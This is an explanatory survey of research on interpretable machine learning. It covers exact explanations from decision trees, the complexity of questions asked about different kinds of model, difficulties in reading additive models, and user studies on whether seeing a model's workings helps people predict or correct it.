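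On a laptop, Izza and colleagues removed the redundancy from the capped trees in an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, compared with the 70 seconds each had taken to train. Removing it from the deeper trees took 0.29 seconds. The shortened reason is exact, like the rule from Bank A's tree.

However, the shortened reason may not be the only one. In a tree trained on insurance data, one path of ten tests had 39 different minimal sufficient sets, each with two to four features. A customer who saw only one set could wrongly conclude that the features it left out were irrelevant, even though some of them appear in other sets that also guarantee the same result.

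*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) concludes from this work that the interpretability of trees and similar models is a myth, if interpretability means giving succinct explanations. The measurements support this conclusion when a tree has to provide short reasons on its own, but the same research shows that a program can shorten the tree's paths into short, exact reasons almost instantly. The measurements also concern trees, not readers, so they don't show how often a redundant condition misleads people or how often they simply skip over it.

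### Questions that a program can answer

Whether a path can be shortened is one question about a tree that a program can answer quickly. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare kinds of models with yes/no features and a yes/no prediction by how hard such questions are for a computer to answer. They call one kind of model more interpretable than another for a given question if that question is fundamentally easier to answer about the first kind.

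| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of features that must change to reverse this prediction? | fast | fast | hard |
| Do these features guarantee the prediction? | fast | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | hard | fast | harder still |
| If some features are fixed, how many of the possible cases get a yes? | fast | hard | hard |

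"Fast" means computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. "Hard" means nobody knows a method that is always fast, and computer scientists widely believe none exists.

The first question can be answered quickly for a tree because a program can work upwards from the leaves. At each test it records the fewest changes that would lead to a different prediction, and the number recorded at the top is the answer. An ordinary neural network has no separate paths to work through. In the worst case, the time taken by every known method may grow much faster than the network's size.

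The last question in the table can reveal faults that someone following single paths would miss. The four-leaf loan tree has three tests, which can be treated as yes/no features: at least two late payments, a debt ratio above 50%, and accounts more than five years old on average. Together they allow eight kinds of applicant. If the lender fixes the debt ratio at above 50%, four kinds are left, and the tree predicts repayment for only one of them, the applicant with at least two late payments and old accounts. Any lender would see a fault in a tree that accepts heavily indebted people only if they have repeatedly paid late.

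A program could answer the same question about a tree with 1,024 leaves, but a lender would have to think of asking it. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) proposes a language for asking many such questions about a tree, on the principle that no single kind of explanation is always best. It illustrates the approach with trees of 500 leaves that classify images of handwritten digits.

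Trees are better than linear models for some tasks and worse for others. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction is computationally hard for trees but fast for linear models. The quick procedure for shortening a path avoids this difficulty by stopping at any set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. On the insurance path, it might return a set of four features although another set has only two. Linear models do worse at exact counting, but Barceló and colleagues show that approximate counting can be done in reasonable time for a linear model, which is generally not possible for a neural network.

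These results support the claim that trees are easier to explain than neural networks, but they concern the worst case, and a question that is hard in general may be manageable for a particular network. The ranking also depends on which questions one chooses. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to people and theirs refers to computing time. They do show that when a tree becomes too large for a person to follow, a program can still answer several useful questions about it exactly.

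### How people read trees

Researchers often treat a tree's size as a measure of how hard it is to understand. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) argues that relying on size can produce trees too simple to be accurate or comprehensible, so it studies empirically which properties of a tree affect people's understanding.

Earlier research suggested that size alone is a poor guide to how hard a model is to understand. A few long rules were harder to understand than a larger number of short rules with the same total length. Each path in a tree is a rule, so a deep, lopsided tree should be harder to read than a shallow one with the same number of tests. People also had more trouble understanding models that conflicted with what they already knew about the subject.

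The rules in a decision tree can also be presented as a decision table or as written rules. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared the three formats in a study of inexperienced users. Experience may also change how long a path a person can follow. Sokol and Vogt note that repeated exposure lets people combine several items into one familiar chunk. A loan officer who uses the same tree every day might come to see "high debt and new accounts" as a single type of applicant, while someone who applies for a loan once has no chance to learn this.

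Even a small tree can mislead people about which features matter. In an experiment that Sokol and Vogt cite, Bell and colleagues found that people tend to pick the feature at the root as the most important. This can be wrong, as the tree for *x₁* OR *x₂* shows. The rule treats the two features alike, so a training program could just as well have put *x₂* at the root. The predictions would have been the same, but a reader who judged by position would have named *x₂* instead of *x₁* as more important.

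## Can a person read an additive model correctly?

Someone looking for faults in a decision tree may have to compare hundreds of leaves. In an additive model without pairwise terms, they can check one curve at a time. With pairwise terms, the full formula is

*score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …*

Each single-feature *f* is still a curve, but a pairwise term depends on two features together, so programs usually draw it as a heatmap, a grid whose colours represent numbers. Statisticians call these models generalised additive models, or GAMs.

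When the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone will default on a loan, the score is usually in log-odds. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), so a score of 0 means a probability of 50%.

### One prediction, term by term

Take the applicant with three late payments, a debt ratio of 35% and accounts that are eight years old on average. An additive model with one pairwise term might give these contributions (the numbers are invented):

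| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline *b* | | −1.5 |
| Late payments | three | +0.9 |
| Debt ratio | 35% | −0.2 |
| Average age of accounts | eight years | −0.4 |
| Late payments and age of accounts together | three, eight years | +0.3 |

The total is −0.9, which is a 29% probability of default. The score is easy to add up but hard to read as a probability. Adding 0.9 to a score always multiplies the odds by about 2.5, but this raises the probability from 14% to 29% if the score was −1.8, and from 89% to 95% if it was 2.1. The curve for late payments therefore cannot show by how many percentage points they change the probability, because that depends on the rest of the applicant's score. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) accordingly treats additive models as simulatable and decomposable only to a degree that depends on such conversions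 and on the pairwise terms.

The height of a curve also depends on a convention. If a programmer raised the whole late-payments curve by 1 and lowered the whole debt curve by 1, every prediction would stay the same, but late payments would seem to count against everyone. Programs avoid this by centring: they subtract each curve's average over the training data and add it to *b*. The +0.9 then means 0.9 above this curve's average over the training data. If the lender centred the same model on a group with more late payments, the +0.9 would shrink. The difference between two points on one curve would not change, so differences are safer to read than heights.

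### Thirty curves

To reproduce one prediction from a model with thirty features, a reader must look up thirty values and add them. This is tedious, but a reader with a pencil need not hold them all in mind. Remembering how the model behaves is much harder. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) measure the mental effort in visual chunks, the stretches of a curve between turning points. A curve with two turning points has three chunks, so thirty such curves have ninety, far more than the seven or so items that Rudin cites as a human limit. Thirty features also allow 435 pairs, although programs normally select only some of them.

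It is also hard to say what drove a prediction when thirty small contributions produced it. A program can help by looking for a few features whose values guarantee the result. To test whether three features guarantee a refusal, it adds their contributions to the values of all the other curves at their most favourable to the applicant, and checks whether the total still means refusal.

In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove that a program can quickly find the smallest such set for a model without pairwise terms if each feature has only a few possible values. If the features can take a huge range of values and the curves come from neural networks or ensembles of trees, the problem becomes computationally hard, because even finding a curve's most favourable point can be difficult. It remains easy for the smooth curves of classical statistics. So two models that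 look equally readable can differ greatly in how easily a program can explain them.

### Features that move together

Suppose a lender records the share of credit that each applicant used this month and last month, and the two shares are always equal in its data. If *x* is that share, a risk model with the curves 2*x* for this month and 0 for last month makes the same predictions as one with *x* and *x*, or one with 3*x* and −*x*. A reader would conclude from the first model that last month doesn't matter, from the second that both months matter equally, and from the third that heavy borrowing last month makes a person safer. The lender can't tell from its data which conclusion is right.

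These are still three different models, and they give scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.6 to a new applicant who used 60% this month and 20% last month. The applicant's score therefore depends on which model was chosen, and the data did not settle that choice. Each pair of curves accurately describes its own model, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about borrowers.

Statisticians call the general problem concurvity. It arises when some functions of the features add up to a constant throughout the data, as *x* and −*x* do here. Adding a multiple of those functions to the model's curves then doesn't change its predictions on that data. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) show in *Curve Your Enthusiasm* that checking for correlated features may not reveal concurvity. In one of their examples, the first feature is a random number centred on zero and the second is its absolute value. The two are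 uncorrelated, yet a V-shaped curve on the first feature reproduces the second exactly.

Siems and colleagues propose a penalty during training:

*prediction error + λ × average correlation between the features' contributions*

where the correlations count as positive whatever their sign. They tested it on data in which only the first of two features affects the outcome. When the two features were identical, models trained without the penalty used both, and models trained with it settled on one or the other with no preference for the right one. When the correlation was 0.9, the penalised models chose the right feature more often. The penalty had little effect on accuracy unless it was very strong.

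The penalty makes the curves tidier, but they can still be arbitrary. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, use simulated data in which three features directly determine the outcome. One of them is almost exactly the square of a fourth feature. A model using the correct three had a typical error of 0.528, and one that used the fourth feature in place of its near-square had an error of 0.539. With real data, where nobody knows the correct three, a gap that small would hardly show which model is correct. Zhang and colleagues also found that the penalty can leave contributions uncorrelated in the ordinary sense but still dependent on each other.

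When features move together, the data determine their combined contribution much better than its division between them. In the lender's case, the combined contribution is 2*x* in all three models. This is a reason to read such features as a group, and *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) extends the usual importance score from single features to groups. However, different ways of fitting a model don't always lead to different curves. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) fitted additive models to Californian house prices by several quite different methods, and the curves agreed across the methods that settled on a stable solution.

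### Different curves from the same data

Programs for fitting additive models also differ in the kinds of curve they tend to produce. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared several of them on ten datasets. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a person who reoffended, above a random negative one. The four leading programs had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their curves could look very different.

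Two programs fitted additive models to data on 6,172 Florida defendants, taken from the county data behind the dispute over COMPAS. Race had almost no effect in the model from the program that always works on the most informative feature next, but a strong effect in the model from the program that fits smooth curves. The two models predicted about equally well, with AUCs of 74.5% and 74.3% respectively. They also differed in the effect of how long a defendant had been held, which was a flat line in one model and a steep rise in the other.

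An auditor who saw only the first model might conclude that the data contain no racial bias. Chang and colleagues warn that a model relying on few features can hide such bias in other features correlated with race. When they removed race from a model that normally spreads its effects over many features, the overall error rose by only 0.1%, but the error for Asian defendants rose by 6%. The second figure is uncertain because that group had just 31 people, but it shows how an average can hide a change for a small group.

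A second dataset, on deaths in intensive care, shows how a smooth curve can hide a fault in the data. Doctors often don't measure blood oxygen in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. Two of the three most accurate types of model have a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332, which would alert a careful reader. The smooth model cannot represent such a drop, so its curve is distorted between 300 and 600 and underestimates patients' risk in that range.

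Chang and colleagues prefer programs that build curves from small decision trees, partly because these can pick up sudden changes. The tree-based curves for blood pressure dip near 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. But when Chang and colleagues simulated outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based programs drew a jump at 225 anyway. To tell whether a jump is real, a reader therefore needs evidence from outside the model, such as knowledge of how doctors treat patients.

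### Effects that move into a pairwise term

Pairwise terms create a deeper ambiguity than correlated features do. When features are correlated, the prediction for a sufficiently unusual applicant could still show which model a lender is using. But when a model has pairwise terms, different curves can describe exactly the same model, so no applicant's prediction could distinguish between them.

Suppose a score rises by one point only if an applicant has both gone bankrupt and missed rent. There are many ways to write this rule as an additive model, including these three:

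| Version | *b* | Bankruptcy | Missed rent | Pairwise term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 if both |
| Second | 0 | +1 if yes | +1 if yes | −1 if either or both |
| Purified | 0.25 | +0.25 if yes, −0.25 if no | +0.25 if yes, −0.25 if no | +0.25 if both or neither, −0.25 if only one |

Bankruptcy seems harmless on its own in the first version and seems to subtract a full point in the second. An applicant who has gone bankrupt but never missed rent scores 0 in all three versions.

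In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) settle the matter by convention. Whatever a single feature can account for belongs in that feature's curve, and the pairwise term keeps only the rest. Their procedure, purification, averages each row and column of the pairwise grid, subtracts that average from the grid, and adds it to the matching point on a single-feature curve. In the first version, the pairwise term is 0 for bankrupt applicants who paid their rent and 1 for those who missed it. The average of 0.5 moves to the bankruptcy curve, leaving −0.5 and +0.5 in the grid. The procedure continues until every row and column averages zero, and then moves the average of each curve into *b*.

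The result depends on how common each kind of applicant is. When all four combinations are equally common, as assumed in the table, bankruptcy and missed rent each make a difference of 0.5 on their own curves. If half of all applicants had missed rent but only a tenth had gone bankrupt, and the two were unrelated, the purified curves would show a difference of 0.5 for bankruptcy and 0.1 for missed rent. Bankruptcy would then look five times as important as missed rent, even though the model was the same.

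The effect can be large in real models. Lengerich and colleagues trained a model of California house prices with a pairwise term for latitude and longitude. Before purification, the term's map had its highest values in the Pacific Ocean. Afterwards, the map showed the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. In models of the Florida data, the strength of the single-feature effects varied considerably with the population that Lengerich and colleagues assumed.

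Some programs reduce the problem by fitting the single-feature curves before adding any pairs, and *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) builds a similar separation into training. Readers can then compare models that follow the same convention, if they also know which population the convention assumes. Purification does not help with correlated features, because it only determines where to record effects the model already has.

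### Features that nobody can name

A person can read a curve correctly only if they understand what its horizontal axis measures. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) notes that one popular kind of additive model, the explainable boosting machine, cannot work directly from raw images. It needs a small number of measurements that people can name and plot.

A lender could have a neural network turn each applicant's cover letter into an embedding of 300 numbers and give those numbers to an additive model. The lender would then have an exact curve for each number. The curve for number 112 might rise from −0.2 to +0.4, but nobody could use it to tell an applicant what to write differently.

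Features with clear names can mislead too if one is calculated from another. Suppose a model that predicts default uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. An applicant who owes $20,000 gets a raise from $40,000 to $50,000, so the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If the change in income adds 0.1 to the applicant's risk score and the change in the ratio subtracts 0.3, the raise lowers the score by 0.2. Someone who looked only at the income curve would think the raise had made default more likely.

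### When one curve is enough

Defenders of additive models reply that people don't need to grasp the whole model at once. Chang and colleagues, despite their criticism, say that people can easily simulate an additive model by reading values off its graphs and adding them. Abdul and colleagues also think each graph is readable by itself, but that many graphs together can overwhelm people.

The reply is right about a model with no pairwise terms. In such a model, a feature's curve shows exactly what the feature contributes, how the score would change if only that feature changed, and whether the score always rises with it. A reader doesn't need the other 29 curves for any of this. The main exception is a feature that cannot change without changing another, as in the income example. The curve also describes only the model's score, so it doesn't show a borrower what would actually make default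 less likely.

When a feature has pairwise terms, its own curve doesn't show its full effect on the prediction. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, in which the hour of the day has one curve and seven heatmaps. Moving from 8 am to 10 am on a working day lowers the prediction by 257 to 430 rentals in most cases, depending on the other features, and no single plot shows that range.

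Whether a model needs pairwise terms depends on the data. In the same paper's tests on FICO's credit data, a purely additive model was right 72.8% of the time, one with pairwise terms 72.9%, and a black box of boosted trees 71.7%. A lender would lose almost no accuracy by using a model whose curves can each be read on their own. For bicycle rentals, the typical error was 100 without pairwise terms, 55 with them and 39 for the black box. Because of commuters, the hour affects rentals differently on working days and days off, and a single curve has to average the two. Di Cecco found an intermediate case in Californian house prices. Penalizing interactions in a neural network removed 91% of them and raised the squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378, but removing nearly all of them raised it to 0.470.

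### What readers got right

Abdul and colleagues tested how well people read models that predict house prices from 12 features. One group saw a full additive model as a set of line graphs. Another saw a simple linear model as a bar chart, and a third saw a hybrid with fewer curves and some bars. Participants tried to memorise the charts, then drew some of the relationships from memory. Finally, with the charts back in view, they worked out how much the price would change if one feature changed by a given amount.

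People took longest to read the full additive model and remembered its curves least accurately. One participant said that some of the curves "didn't seem much different from random noise". But the group shown this model gave the most accurate answers about changes to a feature, ahead of the hybrid group and well ahead of the group shown bars, some of whom struggled to multiply by the weights. This supports the defenders' reply that a person can use a curve correctly without remembering the model it belongs to.

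However, the participants were unusually good at reading charts. Of the 1,858 people who attempted the survey, only 398 passed a screening test on line and bar charts. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay users could not interpret such explanations effectively. The questions also concerned one feature at a time and a price in dollars, so participants did not have to interpret log-odds or pairwise terms.

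The 2026 paper on bicycle rentals tested pairwise terms directly. It proposes conditional additive models, which replace heatmaps with several curves for one feature and a rule for choosing among them. For example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the working-day curve adds 246 rentals to the prediction, while the day-off curve subtracts 122. Even these curves are not always enough by themselves, because a change in the hour can also switch the curve for temperature. The prediction then jumps, and a dotted line on the plot marks where this happens.

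In an online study, 25 people answered questions about how changing the hour would affect the prediction. They were right 54% of the time with the conditional curves and 34% of the time with a curve and heatmaps. On the harder question of how long the prediction would take to fall by 50 rentals, they were right 40% and 12% of the time, respectively. The questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers may have been guesses.

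The comparison favours the conditional curves because everyone saw them first, after a warm-up that used only that format. Practice with the curves or tiredness by the time the heatmaps appeared could explain part of the gap. The low scores are harder to attribute to the order, since people got nearly half the answers wrong even with the better format and written instructions. The 13 participants who rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning did better with the conditional curves, getting 65% right, but got only 31% right with the heatmaps.

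## Do people who can see a model's workings understand it better or catch more of its mistakes?

Every participant in the house-price study by Abdul and colleagues could see how the model worked, so the study could not test whether seeing a model's workings helps. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and published their hypotheses before collecting the data. They showed the workings to some participants and hid them from others, while keeping the predictions the same. Seeing the workings of a very simple model helped people predict its output. It did not make them follow good predictions more closely, and in three of the four experiments it made them worse at correcting a bad one.

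### The apartment experiments

Participants used a linear model to help them estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment, such as its floor area, its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and its distance from the subway. For each apartment but one, everyone also saw the same predicted price. Some participants had a model that used two of the features, and others had one that used all eight. Half of each group saw the model's coefficients, the numbers it multiplies the features by, and the other half saw only its predictions.

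The two-feature model was short enough to memorise:

*price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000*

The eight-feature model kept these figures and added terms for the other six features. Both explained 82% of the variation in prices.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then saw twelve new ones. For each, the 998 people who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The other 252 estimated the prices without a model.

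Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured simulatability by how far people's guesses of the model's predictions were from the actual predictions. They also measured how far people's own price estimates were from those predictions. For the first ten apartments, which were ordinary, it made sense to stay close to the model's predictions because they were more accurate than the participants' own estimates. The model overvalued the last two apartments, which had odd layouts, so people were better off departing from its predictions.

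The oddest apartment was an invented one with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives

*$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000*

and the second and third bathrooms account for $700,000 of that. Few buyers would pay so much for extra bathrooms in a home with a single bedroom. The other odd apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000.

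### Predicting, following and correcting the model

People who saw the two coefficients guessed the model's predictions more accurately than everyone else (p < 0.001), because they could do the sum themselves. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the presentation had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. But people who saw eight coefficients guessed less accurately than everyone else, including people who saw none. Eight multiplications are hard to do in one's head, and trying to do them may work less well than guessing from the practice examples.

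On ordinary apartments, people who saw the model's two coefficients followed its predictions about as closely as people who had the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5), although they reported more confidence in their model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. All the groups with a model estimated prices better than the group without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

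On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to its inflated price than people who did not (p = 0.003), so they corrected the error less. On the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price, but people who saw coefficients gave estimates further from the real selling price. People with no model did better on that apartment than people with one.

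New York prices are unusually high, which might have made participants unsure of their own judgment. The second experiment, with 750 new people, therefore used prices a tenth as high, closer to those in the rest of the country. People who saw two coefficients were again the best at predicting the model's output but followed it no more closely. People who saw coefficients again corrected the three-bathroom price less (p < 0.001), but they were no longer significantly more confident in the model.

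Visible coefficients did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find the flaw. They designed the odd apartments after seeing from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they say that this would have been harder with a black box. They were looking for weaknesses in the model as a whole, whereas their participants were pricing one apartment after another. An interpretable model may therefore help an auditor much more than it helps an everyday user.

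### The information-overload account

People who saw more of the model were worse at correcting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients overloaded them with numbers, so they failed to notice the odd layout.

They also suggest that people anchored on their earlier guesses, which pulled their next estimates closer. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they estimated the price. People who knew the formula could work out that the model would predict a high price for the three-bathroom apartment, while those who didn't guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the strange layout. That wrong assumption may have helped them, because the guess they could still see was more sensible.

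The third experiment, with 1,000 new people, was designed for another purpose but gave the first hint of how to avoid the problem. Participants priced all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. They then saw the model's predictions beside their own estimates, which they could revise. This time, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference to how well people corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment (p = 0.847). Pricing each apartment unaided may have made them look at it properly, and the screen now showed their own estimate.

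The experiment's main purpose was to measure the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards a prediction after seeing it:

*weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|*

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The planned comparison, between a model with two visible coefficients and the eight-feature black box, again found no significant difference (p = 0.205). But the two models differ in the number of features as well as their visibility, so this comparison could miss an effect of visibility alone. An analysis that separates the two did find such an effect (p = 0.001), and the signs of the published statistics imply that people who saw coefficients gave the model more weight. In the corresponding analysis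 of the first experiment, however, people who saw coefficients strayed slightly further from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). The evidence that seeing coefficients helps people follow good predictions is therefore inconsistent.

The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation directly with 800 people. It used only the two-feature model. Participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, so they could not anchor on that guess. They saw two apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms, one of them only 350 square feet. Half of the participants also saw a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination and asked them to consider it.

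Without the message, people who saw coefficients again corrected the model less on both apartments. With it, they did about as well as the others: the difference was almost exactly zero for the larger apartment and not significant for the smaller one (p = 0.101). The results for the 726-square-foot apartment across all four experiments were:

| Experiment | People | Set-up | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the price |
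|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,250 | New York prices | less correction (p = 0.003) |
| Second | 750 | prices divided by ten | less correction (p < 0.001) |
| Third | 1,000 | own estimate first | no significant difference (p = 0.847) |
| Fourth, no message | 397 | no guessing of the model's prediction | less correction (p < 0.001) |
| Fourth, with message | 403 | message about the odd layout | no significant difference (p = 0.996) |

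In the fourth experiment, the harm appeared even when participants had no earlier guess in front of them, so it doesn't depend on anchoring. The result fits the overload account but doesn't prove it. Seeing that three bathrooms add $1,050,000 also gives a person a reason to accept a high price, and a message that the layout is odd would weaken that reason as well as draw attention to the layout. Measuring what participants had noticed might have distinguished these explanations, but none of the experiments did so. Two coefficients are also not much information to take in, and if the amount of information were the whole problem, eight should have done clearly more harm. But the number of features had no strong effect on how well people corrected the model.

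Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that designers could ask users for their own estimate first, hide a model's internals until someone asks for them, or train a second model to flag unusual cases. The last is harder than the experiment makes it seem, because the researchers already knew which apartments would fool their model. A real warning system would have to find such cases itself.

### Limits of the apartment experiments

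The participants were lay people who received a flat fee of between $1.00 and $2.50, so they lost no money by not correcting a bad prediction. A property valuer might have noticed the bathrooms regardless of what else was on the screen. The experiments also tested only one kind of model and one kind of mistake, so they can't show how people would react to the coefficients of a credit score, or to a decision tree that gives strange results for some applicants.

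Details of the two models may have mattered too. People with the two-feature model could see six facts it ignored, which might have made it look crude. The eight-feature model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms. The negative coefficient compensated for the overlap between that total and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but could easily look like an error.

Despite these limits, the main result is a counterexample to the idea that showing people how a model works can only help them. If visible workings reliably helped ordinary users catch errors, they should have done so here, because the model was linear, its formula fitted on one line, and participants had to correctly answer a question about the number of features before they could start.

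### A test with bonuses for accuracy

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 participants to predict how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, using six features such as the temperature and the time of day. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accurate predictions. They had help from an additive model that was wrong by about 80 rentals on average, and about half saw the model's curves before they began.

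The experiment also varied how much control people had. Some could not change the model's predictions, some could adjust them by up to 50 rentals, and some could change them freely. People in the first two groups had to decide at the start whether to use the model at all. If they declined, they made all 20 predictions without seeing its output. The average errors, in rentals, were:

| Control over the predictions | Saw the curves | Did not see the curves |
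|---|---|---|
| None | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Up to 50 rentals | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Unlimited | 96.6 | 102.7 |
| Everyone | 108.8 | 115.9 |

People who saw the curves had a smaller average error at every level of control, but the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.09). They were also hardly more likely to choose the model (64%, compared with 60% of those who had not seen the curves). Control had a much clearer effect on this choice, as 74% of people chose the model when they could adjust its predictions by up to 50 rentals, compared with 51% when they could not change them.

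This is weak evidence either way. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that an experiment would need 1,289 people to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they observed, and theirs had 280. The curves might still help a little.

Even a real gain would not prove that people understood the model better, because the curves show how the weather and the hour affect rentals and could help someone who had declined the model and was guessing without it. On the other hand, participants saw the curves before they knew they would have to choose whether to use the model, and Bohlen and colleagues did not measure how closely anyone studied them. A display that people could consult or experiment with during the task might have worked better.

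The experiment had no planted mistake like the three-bathroom apartment, so it provides little evidence about error detection. Sixty-eight people beat the model, and 67 of them could see its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that seeing the predictions let people find and correct the model's weaknesses, although small changes to a good prediction will sometimes improve it by luck.

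### Do people find black boxes harder to understand?

The apartment and bicycle experiments used interpretable models and hid or revealed their workings. In practice, a school or tax office would choose between an interpretable model and a real black box. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared these options in two studies, one with 168 people who worked in education and one with 168 who worked in real estate.

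The education models predicted whether a student would fail, and the housing models predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant worked with one interpretable model, either a linear model shown with its formula or a decision tree shown as a diagram. They also worked with one black box, a random forest, which combines many trees. Some people saw the random forest alone, and others saw it with SHAP, a post-hoc method that attributes part of each prediction to each feature. All participants also received a general description of the model, including each feature's overall importance.

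For each model, participants had to predict its output for one case and name the feature that influenced the model most. They did not do significantly better or worse on either task with interpretable models than with black boxes, but they found the interpretable models more confusing.

People in education predicted the output best with the black box and no explanation, while people in real estate did so with the black box and SHAP. People were best at naming the most important feature when they had the linear model or the black box with SHAP. They were worst with the decision tree because they tended to choose the feature at its root.

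Bell and colleagues propose that extra information confuses people, much as the overload account does. They also argue that a user can understand a model by knowing what it does, without knowing how it does it. Someone who has learned that a model labels large, well-built houses as expensive can often predict its output without a formula.

But that success may reflect what people know about houses more than what they know about the model. The models were right in more than 80% of cases, so a participant who judged houses well would usually agree with them. A better test of understanding would use cases where the model's prediction conflicts with common sense, like the apartment with three bathrooms.

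Bell and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the question about the most important feature. People saw a single student or house but were asked which feature mattered most to the model overall. Some answered for the case in front of them, so the scores probably understate what people understood. The list of important features also gave away much of the answer, whichever model people had. Each person answered each question only once per model, so the studies could have missed modest differences. The studies are evidence against a large, general advantage for interpretable models, but they don't establish that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand.

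People's opinions about explanations are a poor substitute for such tests. In *Stop overkilling simple tasks with black-box models and use transparent models instead*, Rizzo, Marcuzzo and colleagues (2023) asked 20 people with a stake in fruit grading to compare explanations of how ripe a crate of bananas was. Seven chose an exact explanation from a decision tree, which showed where the fruit's average colour fell among the colours for each grade. Ten preferred post-hoc heat maps of a neural network, although the highlighted regions looked random to the researchers. The other three found none useful.

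### Working through a model that is fully visible

If seeing a model's workings often fails to help, one reason may be that people can't do much with them. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested this with three models whose every step was visible: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model whose score is converted to a probability) and a very small neural network. Participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet that led them through each multiplication and addition.

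The researchers trained the models on artificial data with features called *a*, *b* and so on, so nobody could succeed by knowing about houses. Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one input. Then one feature changed slightly, and they had to say what the new answer would be. For the two arithmetic models they could see their earlier calculations but had no blank worksheet for the new ones. Of 1,000 people, 930 passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Their results were:

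| Model | First answer right | Answer after the change right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns, so these scores overstate how many people could run the models. If everyone who couldn't work out the answer guessed at random, only about 54% of people managed to run the decision tree, and about 27% the logistic regression. Researchers routinely call both models interpretable, and both came with instructions for every step.

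The tree was significantly easier than the other two models on both tasks. The regression and the neural network did not differ significantly on the first task, in which people followed similar worksheets. On the second task, people did better with the regression than with the network, where they did no better than chance. Some people could therefore carry out the network's whole calculation without being able to say what a small change would do, which fits Sokol and Flach's comparison with the Chinese Room. The calculation also took more than half an hour in some cases.

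Slack and colleagues wanted a simple measure of difficulty that would work for any model, so they tried counting the operations a computer performs to reach a prediction. In one example, a path with five tests through a decision tree took 17 operations, and a path with ten tests took 32. People made more mistakes on trees as the count rose, but there was no clear trend for the two arithmetic models. Each arithmetic model covered only a narrow range of operation counts, and some people may not have understood the worksheets at all.

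Visible rules can be hard to use for reasons other than length. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied several features of if-then rules one at a time. The rules described which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on outside knowledge. Participants had to choose a suitable recommendation, check one the system had made, or say whether a change in the alien's situation would make a difference.

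People took about one second longer to answer correctly for each extra line of rules, and about six seconds longer for each extra concept, meaning a combination of conditions that the rules used repeatedly. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect. So counting rules would leave out much of what slows readers down.

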